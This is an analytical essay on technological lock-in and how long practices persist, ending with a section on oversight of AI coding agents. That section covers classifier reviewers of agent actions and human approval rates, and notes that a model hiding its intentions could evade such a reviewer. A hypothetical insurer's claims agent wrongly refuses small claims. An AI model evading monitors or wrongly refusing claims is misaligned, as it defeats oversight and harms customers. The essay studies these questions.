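Hossain and Morgan ran 60 contests, and no group got stuck on the worse platform, even when it had been the only one available for the first third of the contest. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) quotes their conclusion that the market "always manages to solve the QWERTY problem".

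Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment with 108 students at a Norwegian business school. With the original payoffs they got almost the same result. They then raised a single number in each of the two payoff tables that Hossain and Morgan had used. In one of them, the payoffs after fees looked like this:

| A player's position | Original payoff | Changed payoff |
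| --- | --- | --- |
| On the better platform with everyone else | 9 | 9 |
| On the worse platform with everyone else | 7 | 7 |
| On the worse platform with both members of the other pair, while one's partner is on the better one | 8 | 19 |
| Alone on either platform | 1 | 1 |

In theory, raising the payoff from 8 to 19 shouldn't matter. A player in the third position who moved to the better platform would get only 1, so staying is the best move at either payoff. The position is also unstable, because the partner left behind earns 1 and would earn more by following.

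In practice, changing the payoffs made a large difference. With the original payoffs and the worse platform opening first, the better platform's share stayed above 80 percent from the eighth round on. With the changed payoffs, it was below 30 percent over the last ten rounds. People's past winnings predicted their choices well, which suggests they were repeating what had paid off before rather than working out where the others would end up.

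Still, this wasn't lock-in. With the changed payoffs, groups almost never settled on the worse platform. Mostly they failed to settle at all, and Heggedal and Helland say in a footnote that these are not QWERTY outcomes. In the last of three contests, 27 percent of players with the changed payoffs switched platform from one round to the next, compared with 4 percent with the original payoffs.

Heggedal and Helland's evidence on incumbents bears more directly on early choices. In the last contest with the changed payoffs shown above, players chose the better platform an average of 51 percent of the time when it had been open first, and 24 percent when the worse platform had been. With the original payoffs, the averages were 99 and 93 percent. After allowing for other influences, they estimate that starting with the worse platform made a player 9 to 11 percentage points less likely to choose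 the better one. The estimate is less certain for the original game. Hossain and Morgan had found no such effect, so a head start seems to have mattered most when people were already having trouble coordinating.

Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011), in *Competing Matchmakers*, extended the work to other kinds of competition. When the platforms differed mainly in quality, markets moved to the more efficient one even where theory allowed both to survive. But as Heggedal and Helland point out, when the worse platform was the safer choice for someone unsure what the others would do, the better one's share stayed around 50 to 60 percent.

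These experiments are good evidence that the need to coordinate isn't enough by itself to lock people in, but they are a weak test of Arthur's theory. Bozzo (2009) objected at the time that the payoffs leave out learning by doing and the growth of complementary products, two of the main reasons a technology improves with use. Nothing accumulates over the 15 rounds, and players can leave at any time without penalty. They are also told the quality of both platforms in writing before they start. Four people can probably coordinate by trial and error much more easily than four hundred insurers can.

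### Nineteen software markets

In *Does Quality Win?*, Tellis, Yin and Niraj (2009) studied real buyers in 19 personal-computer markets from the 1980s and 1990s, mostly for software such as spreadsheets and web browsers. Two raters converted reviews in computer magazines into quality scores from 2 to 10, and the researchers compared changes in these scores with changes in market share.

The leading brand stayed on top for 3.8 years on average. In 17 of the 19 markets, one brand overtook another at least once during the period covered by the data, which averaged about nine years per market. There were 34 such changes in all, and in 30 of them the brand that moved ahead was already better than its rival or had recently become so. A lead in quality took an average of 2.2 years to become a lead in the market.

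Lotus dominated spreadsheets when Microsoft brought out Excel for the PC in 1987. Excel overtook it in the reviews in 1989 and in market share in 1993. WordPerfect also needed four years to turn better reviews into a lead over WordStar, but Microsoft Word then needed only two to do the same to WordPerfect.

Better products usually took longer to gain the lead where people had more reason to use the same product as their colleagues. Better web browsers and personal finance programs took the lead within about three years, which is how long users typically kept software. Better spreadsheets, desktop publishing programs and network operating systems took four or five years. Tellis and colleagues conclude that network effects delay better products but don't stop them. They suggest that some buyers follow quality closely and others copy their colleagues, so copying eventually spreads the better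 product too.

Ratchford (2009), in *Quality May Not Win*, found the evidence impressive but saw a serious gap: the data include only products that companies launched. They leave out any product, however good, that a company never built because it expected network effects to defeat it. This overstates the power of quality by an unknown amount. Ratchford also offers operating systems as a possible counterexample. Network effects should be strongest there, and DOS and then Windows had by then dominated for more than 25 years without being clearly better than the alternatives.

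Ratchford adds that suppliers can make switching easier. Microsoft made Excel compatible with Lotus, so customers could change programs without losing their old files. Excel's success is still encouraging, but it is an example of a wealthy rival making switching easier, so it is weak evidence about customers who don't have that help.

In a comment published alongside Ratchford's, Peter Rossi questioned whether quality mattered more than network size, since the network coefficient in one of the main regressions was almost twice the quality coefficient. Tellis and colleagues replied that the two variables were on different scales. Once standardised, the effect was 0.345 for quality and 0.197 for the network, so quality mattered more, but a rival's existing users are still a meaningful obstacle.

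Jennifer Brown and John Morgan, the same Morgan who ran the laboratory contests, suggested that size may lead to quality over longer periods. They note that Microsoft used its profits to turn a poor first web browser into a good one. A researcher who looked only at the end of such a contest would conclude that the better product had won. Tellis and colleagues found no sign that market share improved a product's reviews in the following year, but using profits to improve a product can take much longer than a year.

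### Where the critics' evidence runs out

David Reibstein, another of the commentators, pointed out that people upgrade constantly in the 19 markets. This is the most important limit on the results. Buyers had magazines that compared the products, bought again every three years or so, and suffered themselves if they chose badly. The critics' case is strongest under these conditions, and it would be rash to expect lasting lock-in to an inferior product where all of them hold.

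In the abstract of a later survey, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) write that claims of lock-in to inferior outcomes lack empirical support "in private markets", but they acknowledge that "in nonmarket contexts less is known".

Even in a private market, outcomes can differ when the costs fall on others. Puffert describes a study by Cowan and Gunby of farmers choosing between chemical pesticides and a system that relies partly on predatory insects. Pesticide drifting from neighbouring fields often makes the second system impossible, so a farmer often can't adopt it alone, however good it is. All the farms in an area have to switch together, and where there are many, the effort of persuading everyone often prevents this. New pests or resistance to the chemicals have sometimes led farmers to switch.

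The claims agent itself is much like a spreadsheet, in that an insurer can try two agents on the same thousand claims, count the errors and buy the better one when its current contract ends. If AI products behave like 1990s software, a clearly better agent should take the lead within a few years, perhaps sooner where contracts are shorter. That is a reason to doubt that any vendor's early lead will last.

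The practices around the agent are much harder to compare. The insurer will learn how many small claims the agent wrongly refuses only if somebody keeps checking a sample, which it has stopped doing. Customers bear much of the cost of those refusals. A 30-day log seems adequate until a dispute arises on day 40, and an insurer that has had no such dispute may renew several times without learning whether 30 days is enough. The person harmed by an error usually has no say in the liability cap.

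So two more questions belong with the five from the theory. Can the people who choose a practice see how well it works before they choose again? And do they suffer if it works badly? If the answer to both is yes, Tellis and colleagues' results are a good guide. If either answer is no, we can't infer much from the software markets or the laboratory contests, because in both of them the people choosing could judge quality and bore the consequences of their own mistakes. In that case the critics' best evidence can't rule out lock-in, though this doesn't make lock-in likely.

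Vendor standards are in between. Engineers can compare two protocols in an afternoon and agree on which is better, but switching alone still doesn't help the insurer. Ratchford's objection applies here too. A supplier that expects everyone to stay with the existing protocol may never build a better one, so engineers would have nothing to compare the existing one with.

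## How long have comparable practices lasted?

The leading brands in 19 software markets kept their lead for 3.8 years on average, but many other practices have lasted far longer. Technical standards often stay in force for decades. Most of the American state policies that voters narrowly approved were still in force a century later. Work routines are harder to classify, because people usually stop adjusting a new one within months but may then keep it for decades.

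AI agents are too new for anyone to have measured how long the practices around them last, so older cases are the best guide. Researchers have measured those cases in quite different ways, which explains some of the variation in how long the practices seem to have lasted.

### Work routines

Tyre and Orlikowski (1994), in *Windows of Opportunity*, studied what three manufacturing and service organisations did with new process technologies after installing them. Users made a burst of changes at the start, while they explored the technology and dealt with unexpected problems, and then changed little for a long period. Researchers had mostly assumed that users improve a technology gradually, as on a learning curve. In an article for managers, *Exploiting Opportunities for Technological Improvement in Organizations* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Tyre and Orlikowski write that changes dropped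 sharply "after the first few months of use". Later bursts came when something unexpected happened or users discovered something new.

Problems still unsolved at the time of the drop tend to become part of the routine. For example, electronic record systems often fit a hospital badly at first, so staff find ways around them. *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* describes three main types of workaround that outlasted the adoption phase. Hospitals buy packaged software to avoid the expense of customising it, but the risks of these workarounds may outweigh the savings.

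A new practice may also never become routine. *Adaptations and modifications to the 15-method in Danish general practice* applies the same idea to a health intervention. Once the early window closes, doctors either gradually drop an intervention if it hasn't become part of their everyday work, or keep it as a fixed routine with some of its problems unsolved.

*Forces Underlying Patterns of Technological Adaptation in Multiple Service Environments* (Orsoni, 1996), a thesis that Tyre supervised, gives several reasons why changes come in bursts. Stopping work to fix something is expensive, so people let problems accumulate and deal with several together. They also notice less as the technology becomes familiar. Meeting production targets takes up their time, members of the installation team move to more urgent projects, and everyone lowers their expectations to match what the technology already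 does. Some changes are technically impossible to make one at a time.

Quiet periods are useful too, because a team that changes something every week can't tell which results come from the technology itself and which come from the latest change. Whether change appears to come in bursts also depends partly on how closely an observer looks. A whole factory can seem to improve steadily because its many technologies go through bursts at different times.

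For the insurer with the claims agent, this suggests that the best time to question unreviewed payments is in the first few months, while employees still find them strange. But three organisations are too few to establish a general rule, and their technologies didn't receive a new model from the vendor every few months. A new model might start another burst if it visibly changes the work, but otherwise employees may have no reason to question the payments again.

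A routine can last much longer than the few months in which it is shaped. Kahrau, in *Repairing Routines*, followed the retail division of a large German bank as it replaced a custom-built system it had used for more than thirty years. By contrast, *Adoption Strategies and Workarounds in the Evolution of Information Infrastructures* found that a shared summary of patients' key information in Scotland kept changing as it spread, because different groups of health and care workers had different ideas about what it was for.

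### The arithmetic of half-lives

A half-life is the time it takes for half of a group of practices, products or rules to be replaced. With a 7-year half-life and a constant risk of replacement, about 9.4% of those remaining are replaced each year (1 − 0.5^(1/7)). A quarter of the original group is left after 14 years and an eighth after 21.

For a practice that people review at regular intervals, the half-life depends on how often they review it and how likely each review is to change it:

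half-life = time between reviews × log(0.5) / log(1 − chance of change at each review)

Suppose many insurers review their log retention every four months, and each review has a 10% chance of changing it. Half the insurers will have changed their retention after about 6.6 reviews, or 26 months.

| Chance of change at each review | Half-life if reviewed every four months | Half-life if reviewed every year |
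| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 11 years | 34 years |
| 10% | 26 months | 6.6 years |
| 30% | 8 months | 1.9 years |

Frequent reviews do little to change a practice if they are a formality. A practice reviewed three times a year, with a 2% chance of change each time, will last longer on average than one reviewed once a year with a 10% chance.

A single half-life can also hide large differences between practices. Suppose half of a company's practices have a half-life of 2 years and the other half have a half-life of 50 years. The company will have replaced half of all its practices after about 7 years, as in the first example, but after 21 years 37% will remain instead of an eighth. Replacement slows because the short-lived practices go first and leave the durable ones, so a slowdown in the total doesn't show that individual practices get harder to change as they age.

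### Software products

*Half-life of Microsoft products is 7 years*, a post by Derek Jones on the blog The Shape of Code, uses a public list of 141 products that Microsoft has discontinued or scheduled to end. Jones counted how many Microsoft still supported at each age and fitted a curve to the counts for ages between 4 months and 22 years. Two other lists of discontinued software had given half-lives of 4 to 8 years. Beyond 22 years the Microsoft products seem to disappear faster, but Jones has too little data from before 2005 to say whether this is real.

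Jones points out a serious weakness in the figure, which is that all three lists contain only discontinued products. Excel has been on sale since the 1980s and isn't counted, so 7 years could be too low for Microsoft's products as a whole. The estimate would still be right if Microsoft ended about the same percentage of its products every year, but companies may well cut more of them when money is short. There is also an error in the other direction, and nobody knows which is larger. The list has almost nothing that ended before 2000, so it misses many short-lived products from the early years.

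Jones also mentions a study in which coding mistakes were more likely to disappear because a programmer changed the code for an unrelated reason than because somebody fixed a reported fault. The insurer's no-review setting could also disappear through an unrelated change, and its replacement might be no better.

### Technical standards

Standards last longer than products, partly because people can improve a standard without abandoning it. In *Essential Patents and Standard Dynamics*, Baron, Blind and Pohlmann followed formal information and communication technology standards that international bodies issued between 1988 and 2008. They distinguished upgrades, which are new versions of the same standard, from replacements, which they defined as withdrawals without a direct successor. For example, an upgraded version of the MPEG-2 video standard succeeded the 1996 version in 2000, and new equipment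 still worked with old equipment.

The paper doesn't give a half-life in years, but its counts allow a rough estimate. Its main sample has 3,551 standards, observed for a total of 36,179 years. By 2010 the standards bodies had withdrawn 367 of them without a successor, or about 1% a year, which implies a half-life of nearly 70 years. Individual versions had much shorter lives. The bodies withdrew 1,709 of those, or 4.7% a year, which implies a half-life of about 15 years.

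The 70-year figure is uncertain because no standard in the data was more than 22 years old. It also depends on the sample. In a wider group of up to 7,625 standards, standards bodies had withdrawn almost 1,900 without a successor by 2010. If the standards in this group were on average about as old as those in the smaller sample, their half-life would be closer to 25 or 30 years. Official withdrawal is also a poor measure of use, since a standards body often keeps an old standard on its list for years after a new generation arrives. For example, two generations of mobile phone standards, GSM and UMTS, were both current when Baron and colleagues wrote.

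In *Factors Influencing the Lifetime of Telecommunication and Information Technology Standards*, Blind found that faster technological change shortened standards' lives, and that survival also differed between countries. AI is changing much faster than telecommunications did in the 1990s, so the lower half-life is probably the better starting point for an AI protocol, and even that may be too long.

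Standards also tend to last longer when they include essential patents, which anyone following the standard would infringe without a licence. Baron and colleagues compared such standards with similar ones that had no essential patents. If both groups had been replaced and upgraded at the same rates, the patented standards would have had 42 replacements and 192 upgrades. They actually had 21 replacements and 350 upgrades.

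A patent holder earns fees only while people use the standard, so it has a reason both to keep improving the standard and to oppose any replacement. Standards bodies work by consensus, so its opposition can cause long delays. Upgrading a standard lowered the risk of replacement for a while, but this explained only part of the difference. Baron and colleagues attribute some of the rest to vested interests and friction. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 21 replacements and companies declare their own patents essential without any outside check. The finding is still a good reason to ask who profits from defending a practice. The insurer's protocol could be updated every year and still be in use twenty years from now.

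### Laws

Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist at Stanford, traced the history of more than 800 American state policies that had gone to close referendums since 1900. According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), passing a referendum made a policy over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later.

Freitas-Groff studied only votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold, because a popular policy might last whatever happened in one referendum. A policy with 50.5% of the vote is hardly more popular than one with 49.5%, so if the first is much more likely to be in force decades later, passing the referendum probably made the difference. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

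After a century, just under 80% of the policies that had barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had barely failed. Many of the failed policies had passed in a later attempt, usually within the first few years or decades.

These two percentages measure different things. If the risk of repeal were constant, 80% survival after 100 years would mean a half-life of about 300 years. But around half of the surviving policies would probably have been in force even if they had lost the original vote, so the effect of the vote itself was shorter-lived. Freitas-Groff puts the half-life of that effect at about 50 years and thinks even this understates it, because most of the erosion happens early. On average, a policy that passes is probably in force for at least 100 more years than if it had failed.

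The insurer's early choice could matter less than it seems for the same reason. If it still keeps its logs for 30 days in 2046, that may be only because storage costs and legal advice have led the whole industry to do so.

A referendum had a less lasting effect if its subject directly affected many people, got a lot of news coverage before the election season, or was likely to attract interest again afterwards. The policy's importance made no clear difference, whether Freitas-Groff rated it personally or used official cost forecasts. Negotiable policies such as taxes also seem to persist less, since a proposal that fails may pass later in a weaker form.

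Freitas-Groff thinks policies persist mainly because people stop paying attention after a vote, and few care enough to reopen the issue. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that voters changed their minds after living with a policy, or that policies created their own support.

*Persistent unilateral action* (2024) argues that policies sometimes create their own support. The Trump administration kept the Obama Justice Department's lenient approach to cannabis despite its supposed opposition, and the paper attributes such cases to interest groups that gain strength under the earlier policy. Freitas-Groff's evidence covers far more policies, so such feedback is probably not the usual reason laws last. It could still matter where a new rule creates an industry with money to defend the rule.

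Smaller samples of Congressional legislation and of referendums in other countries showed a similar pattern. Freitas-Groff guesses that company policy doesn't last as long as public policy, but is very unsure. These results would therefore apply to 30-day log retention if a legislature wrote that period into law, but much less if it were a setting that one IT department controls. Such a law would also be one that few people think about once it has passed.

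### Railway gauges

The railway gauge that George Stephenson took from a coal tramway is the longest-lasting practice in this section. As Puffert recounts, it began with horse-drawn carts more than two hundred years ago and is now used by trains running at 300 kilometres an hour. It was nearly passed over at the start, when a rival team that wanted to build the Liverpool and Manchester Railway proposed a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches. Puffert thinks that railways around the world might have developed very differently if that team had won the contract.

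Many other railway gauges have disappeared. North America replaced its six widely used gauges with one standard fairly quickly once customers wanted to send goods between regions. Large railway systems were forming across those regions, and independent companies cooperated on the change. Conversion was harder where a network had grown large before anyone saw much value in connecting it to others. Australia and Argentina each still have three regional gauges, and India uses two extensively. India and Australia have only recently made substantial progress on a problem over a century old.

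Every region that has settled on a single gauge has chosen one of the earliest. Railways have often paid to join an established standard, but Puffert finds no significant part of the world where they abandoned the early gauges altogether. Converting was useful mostly because it let a railway match its neighbours, which a completely new gauge would not have done. An insurer may likewise find it much easier to justify moving to the popular protocol than to a better one that nobody uses.

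### The durations compared

The table puts these cases in rough order. Some rows give half-lives for a whole group and others describe a single case, so differences between neighbouring rows may not mean much.

| Practice | Duration | How it was measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First burst of changes to a new work technology | A few months | Tyre and Orlikowski tracked changes after installation in three organisations |
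| Microsoft product | Half-life of 7 years | The Shape of Code fitted a curve to 141 discontinued products |
| Version of a technical standard | Half-life of about 15 years | Calculated from withdrawals in the main sample of Baron and colleagues |
| Technical standard | Half-life of roughly 25 to 70 years | Calculated from withdrawals without a successor in their two samples |
| One bank's computer system | Over 30 years | Kahrau reports the age of a single system at replacement |
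| Effect of narrowly passing a state policy | Half-life of about 50 years | Freitas-Groff compared narrow wins with narrow losses |
| Great Western Railway's gauge | Over 50 years | Puffert gives the history of one network |
| Stephenson's gauge on modern railways | Nearly 200 years so far | Puffert gives the history of the most successful gauge |

The first row gives a shaping window, and the others show how long practices persisted. Both figures would be useful for the German bank's old system, but Kahrau studied its end rather than its beginning. Researchers seldom follow one practice from installation to replacement, and a thirty-year study would run longer than most research grants.

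### What reopens a settled practice?

In the organisations Tyre and Orlikowski studied, an unexpected event or a new discovery made people re-examine a technology they had stopped thinking about. Bayerl similarly notes that upheavals can disrupt the adoption of an information system long after it is installed. The German bank replaced its system because of technical and regulatory requirements. Britain got rid of its small coal wagons only through nationalisation after a world war.

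A crisis draws attention to a practice and can make keeping it more expensive than replacing it. An insurer whose agent had wrongly refused thousands of claims would have a reason to pay for human checks, and its management would be ready to discuss them. But waiting for a crisis means accepting the harm that causes it, and some practices do their damage so gradually that a crisis may never come.

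Managers can reopen a practice themselves. Tyre and Orlikowski found the same bursts and quiet periods at several leading Japanese companies, but managers there used the bursts deliberately. The insurer could do something similar by setting a date, perhaps six months after installation, when employees review a sample of small claims again and have the authority to change the setting. This avoids constant interruption, but it works only if the review could realistically lead to a change. In the half-life formula, it raises the chance of change at each review rather than the number of reviews.

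Adapters make it easier to switch when a practice has to be compatible with other people's. Excel's ability to open Lotus files let one office switch before its correspondents did, and an adapter between two AI protocols could do the same for an insurer. But adapters can also prolong the use of an old standard by making incompatibility less of a nuisance. Spain has trains that change gauge as they pass slowly through special equipment near the border, which weakens the case for spending billions on converting its separate gauge.

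A shared switch date helps when neighbours have to change together. In 1886, railways across the American South took two days to move their rails from a gauge of 5 feet to within half an inch of the standard, having prepared the track and many of the vehicles in advance. The shared date meant that no company had to spend years on the wrong gauge while it waited for the others, though the physical work still wasn't cheap.

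A switch day requires something to switch to, and either an authority that can order the switch or a group small enough to agree on it. A few large vendors could plausibly agree on a date for changing a protocol, particularly if they could update their customers' software remotely. Insurers would gain little from a switch day for checking small claims, because each can start doing that alone.

### Do lasting practices just get more attention?

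Railway gauge and the QWERTY keyboard are famous because they lasted. Historians rarely write about practices that ended quickly, such as an office filing code that disappeared after eight months. Anyone who estimates persistence from famous cases will therefore overestimate it, possibly by a lot.

When Jones tells software developers that the average application has a half-life of 4 to 8 years, many of them don't believe it. Most developers spend most of their working lives on long-lived applications, because short-lived ones aren't around long enough for many people to work on them. Their experience is accurate, but it comes mostly from the applications that survived.

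The remedy is to list everything that existed at the start and find out what happened to each item. Baron and colleagues came fairly close to this by following standards from the year of issue. So did Freitas-Groff, who included policies that lost their referendums and policies that states later repealed. Even these lists leave out a lot, because a proposal needs some support to reach a ballot and most office habits never become formal standards.

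By this test, the bank's computer system and Stephenson's gauge are weak evidence. They show that a practice can last thirty or two hundred years, but not how often that happens. A North American railway manager in the 1870s who expected the local gauge to last for centuries would have been right if the line was standard gauge, but wrong on most lines with other gauges. The product figure has the opposite bias, because Jones's list includes only products that Microsoft has ended.

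Studies that trace modern differences between places back to events centuries ago have a separate statistical problem. Suppose towns that had a medieval market have higher incomes today. Neighbouring towns resemble each other for many reasons, including soil, climate, language and government, so old markets and high incomes may be concentrated in the same regions without one having caused the other. The economist Morgan Kelly, and later Timothy Conley and Kelly, found that this spatial correlation inflates many claims of historical persistence.

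The effect can be large. If a study covers 100 towns in 10 regions, and towns in the same region are practically identical, the researcher has about 10 independent observations, not 100. Because the precision of an estimate grows with the square root of the number of observations, treating the towns as independent makes the result look about 3.2 times as precise as it is. A t-statistic, which divides an estimate by its margin of uncertainty, might come out at 4, which would almost never happen by chance, when the correct value is about 1.3, which happens by chance quite often.

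None of the durations in the table depends on comparing places in this way. Freitas-Groff compared policies that had received nearly the same share of the vote, so the critique weakens those results much less than it weakens claims about medieval markets. The critique is a good reason not to add some of the more dramatic figures in that literature to the table, such as differences that supposedly go back many centuries.

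Researchers studying AI practices could easily make the same mistake with companies instead of towns. Suppose a 2036 survey finds that 200 insurers still keep their agents' logs for 30 days. If they all bought their agents from the same two vendors and never changed the setting, the 200 results reflect only two decisions, both made by the vendors.

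## Will people keep delegating to AI without checking?

Until August 14, 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked a person before every file write and every command, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic then made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions, and the agent seldom stops to ask anyone.

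People will probably keep letting agents act without approving each step. This may reduce safety less than it seems to, because most people who approved each step don't appear to have been reading the requests closely. It would be more serious if organisations lost the staff and skills they need to check an agent's results, because those are harder to restore than an approval setting.

### What agents may do without asking

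A delegation default can make the agent ask before each action. It can also approve a class of actions in advance, such as all edits inside one project folder, or let the agent act first and have the person review the result. Claude Code users can choose any of these, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes*. In "accept edits" mode, the agent changes files in the working folder without asking, and the user reviews the changes afterwards.

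In auto mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, checks the agent's actions and blocks any that are destructive, go beyond the user's request or send data somewhere it shouldn't go. The agent usually finds a safer way to continue after a block, but after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user for approval.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a different default for its coding agent, Codex, which works freely inside a project folder and asks a person before going beyond it. Users can hand those requests to an automatic reviewer, but in June 2026 they had to turn it on themselves.

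| Product | Starting default | When the agent asks a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code with a user present (November 2026) | A second model reviews actions | After repeated blocks, or where the user has set a rule requiring it |
| The same, in organisations using its health-privacy configuration | Ask first | Before most edits, commands and network use |
| Claude Code run by a script | Ask first | Nobody is there to answer, so it refuses anything not approved in advance |
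| Most Claude apps on individual and team plans (from late October 2026) | A second model reviews actions | Seldom |
| Codex (June 2026) | Free inside the project folder, with network access off | Before editing files elsewhere or using the network |

Anthropic had first previewed auto mode on March 24, so Claude Code went from prompting users about nearly everything to prompting them about very little in under five months. By November, auto mode was the usual default on every plan. Users who had already chosen another default kept it, though Anthropic asked some of them once whether they wanted to switch.

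### What people did when the agent still asked

Many users had already stopped following the ask-first default. In June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Users approved 97% of the prompts they did see.

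That approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, which suggests that they review a whole plan much more carefully than a long series of individual commands.

Anthropic also tested this. It hired 1,053 people through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

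The classifier stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that the classifier had let through. Together they would have caught 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, and missed 110. On these figures, requiring a person to approve every action adds almost nothing to an automatic check.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in that result. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, and a developer who could lose a database might check more carefully. Real sessions give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

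*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives similar figures from OpenAI's own staff. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions by coding agents, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent could work freely. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted somebody under manual approval. The automatic reviewer approved 713 and denied seven, and the agent stopped to ask the user in only three cases. By April 2026, most use of the Codex desktop app within OpenAI, measured in tokens, used automatic review.

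In tests with invented cases, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of the actions in which an agent overreached. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could write an innocent-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox.

These reviewers look for dangerous or unauthorised actions. The insurer's claims agent is authorised to refuse small claims, and doing so isn't dangerous, so a permission check would allow a wrongful refusal as well as a correct one. A person or another system has to check whether the decision was right.

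### What people do as they gain experience

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study, compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. The Decoder reports that new users ran about 20% of their sessions with full automatic approval, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, and experienced users do seem to still supervise the agent, though more loosely.

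The approval figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study came out the following February. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have been more trusting from the start. Anthropic also notes that Claude Code asked before each action by default, so part of the rise may come from users adjusting its settings as they got to know it.

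People who use chatbots haven't moved steadily towards full delegation. In September 2025, the *Anthropic Economic Index report*, a recurring study of how people use Anthropic's models, found that the share of conversations in which users handed over a complete task had risen from 27% to 39%. But in the March 2026 edition, Anthropic reported that collaborative use of its chatbot had grown slightly and that automation had fallen sharply among customers who connect their own software to its models. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were less likely than newer users to hand over whole tasks.

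For the latest edition, published in June, Anthropic (2026) compared its products on a scale of AI autonomy from 1 to 5. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher than the chatbot and Cowork (Anthropic's agent for office work) taken together. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more when doing the same kinds of task. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chatbot and Cowork, but a single prompt in Claude Code.

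A gap of 0.26 points remained when Anthropic compared sessions running on the same class of model, so the product seems to matter more than the model. But people may also choose Claude Code because they want to hand over a whole task. If the product does shape the habit, vendors have a good deal of influence over how closely their customers supervise AI.

None of these figures shows whether people checked the finished work. Someone can give an agent one instruction and then spend an hour checking the result.

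### A model of how checking stops

In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Angjelin Hila sets out how sensible individual choices could leave everybody delegating too much. It is a model and not a measurement, and the paper has no data on real users. It begins with five strategies, which run from the closest scrutiny to the least:

1. Reflective augmentation. The user argues with the AI's output and accepts a conclusion only after working through the reasons.
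2. Collaborative synthesis. The user and the AI revise the work in turns.
3. Supervisory verification. The AI does the work and the user audits it before using it.
4. Selective offloading. The user checks what matters most and lets the rest through.
5. Instrumental delegation. The user accepts the output unless an error is obvious.

After each use, a person may switch strategies depending on how much they trust the AI, whether they noticed an error, and how burdensome the checking felt. Their next strategy also depends on their current one, their past experience, and whether they care most about output, reliability or understanding.

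Suppose the claims agent gets 2% of decisions wrong. A manager who audits all 500 of the week's claims will find about ten errors. If the manager gets tired of this and checks only 50, they will find about one, and if they stop checking, they will find none. The agent is no better than before, but the manager sees fewer errors, so they may trust it more and feel justified in checking even less.

Hila thinks people who care mostly about output are likely to drift into accepting everything. People who want to understand the work delegate more as their trust grows, but pull back when errors appear. Cautious users end up checking selectively.

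The collective trap is a prisoner's dilemma, where each party does better by acting selfishly but all would be better off if nobody did. Hila specifies only the order of the payoffs, so the numbers here are illustrative. If two insurers both check carefully, each gets 3. If both delegate without checking, each gets 1. If only one checks, it gets 0 because it is slower and more expensive, while its rival gets 5. Each insurer gains by dropping its checks whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3.

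Whether real insurers face these payoffs depends on who bears the cost of errors. Overpayments come out of the insurer's own money, so checking for them may be worthwhile whatever rivals do, in which case there is no trap. Wrongful refusals fit the model better, because customers bear much of the cost and can't easily tell a careful insurer from a careless one when they buy a policy.

Hila treats lock-in of unchecked delegation as one of three possible outcomes. In another, a minority of careful users continues to check. In the third, institutions change the incentives with audits, disclosure rules and penalties. Lock-in may not last if undetected errors accumulate.

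The model gives no probabilities for moving between strategies, so it can't predict how many people will end up using each one. It also has no separate strategy for having a second AI model do the checking, which is now Claude Code's default. Such a check could weaken the trap by making it less effort to be careful, but only for the kinds of error it can detect.

### Do defaults stick?

The best-known evidence that defaults stick comes from pensions. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American company that began automatically enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan. Employees could still opt out, but 86% of those hired under the new rule took part, compared with 49% of those hired the year before.

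The effect looks much smaller over a longer period. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) examined nine such plans, taking into account that employees change jobs and many then withdraw their savings. In the long run, automatic enrolment raised saving by only about 0.6% of income. Some plans also raised contributions automatically over time, which added another 0.3%. Only 40% of employees with that default accepted the first increase.

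These findings are compatible, because a default can determine what most people do in their first year and still have little effect on their savings decades later.

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) tested search engine defaults in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, a field experiment with American computer users. When they asked Google users to choose a search engine, Bing gained only 1.1 percentage points. When they changed the default from Google to Bing, many users didn't change it back. They also paid some people to use Bing for two weeks, and a third of them preferred to keep it. Inattention and unfamiliarity seem to have kept people on their current search engine more than any difficulty in switching did, much as with the Medicare members who stayed in randomly assigned plans.

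This suggests that an insurer would change little by asking managers to pick an approval setting on a form. A month's trial in which somebody checks the claims might change more, because the managers would see what the checks found.

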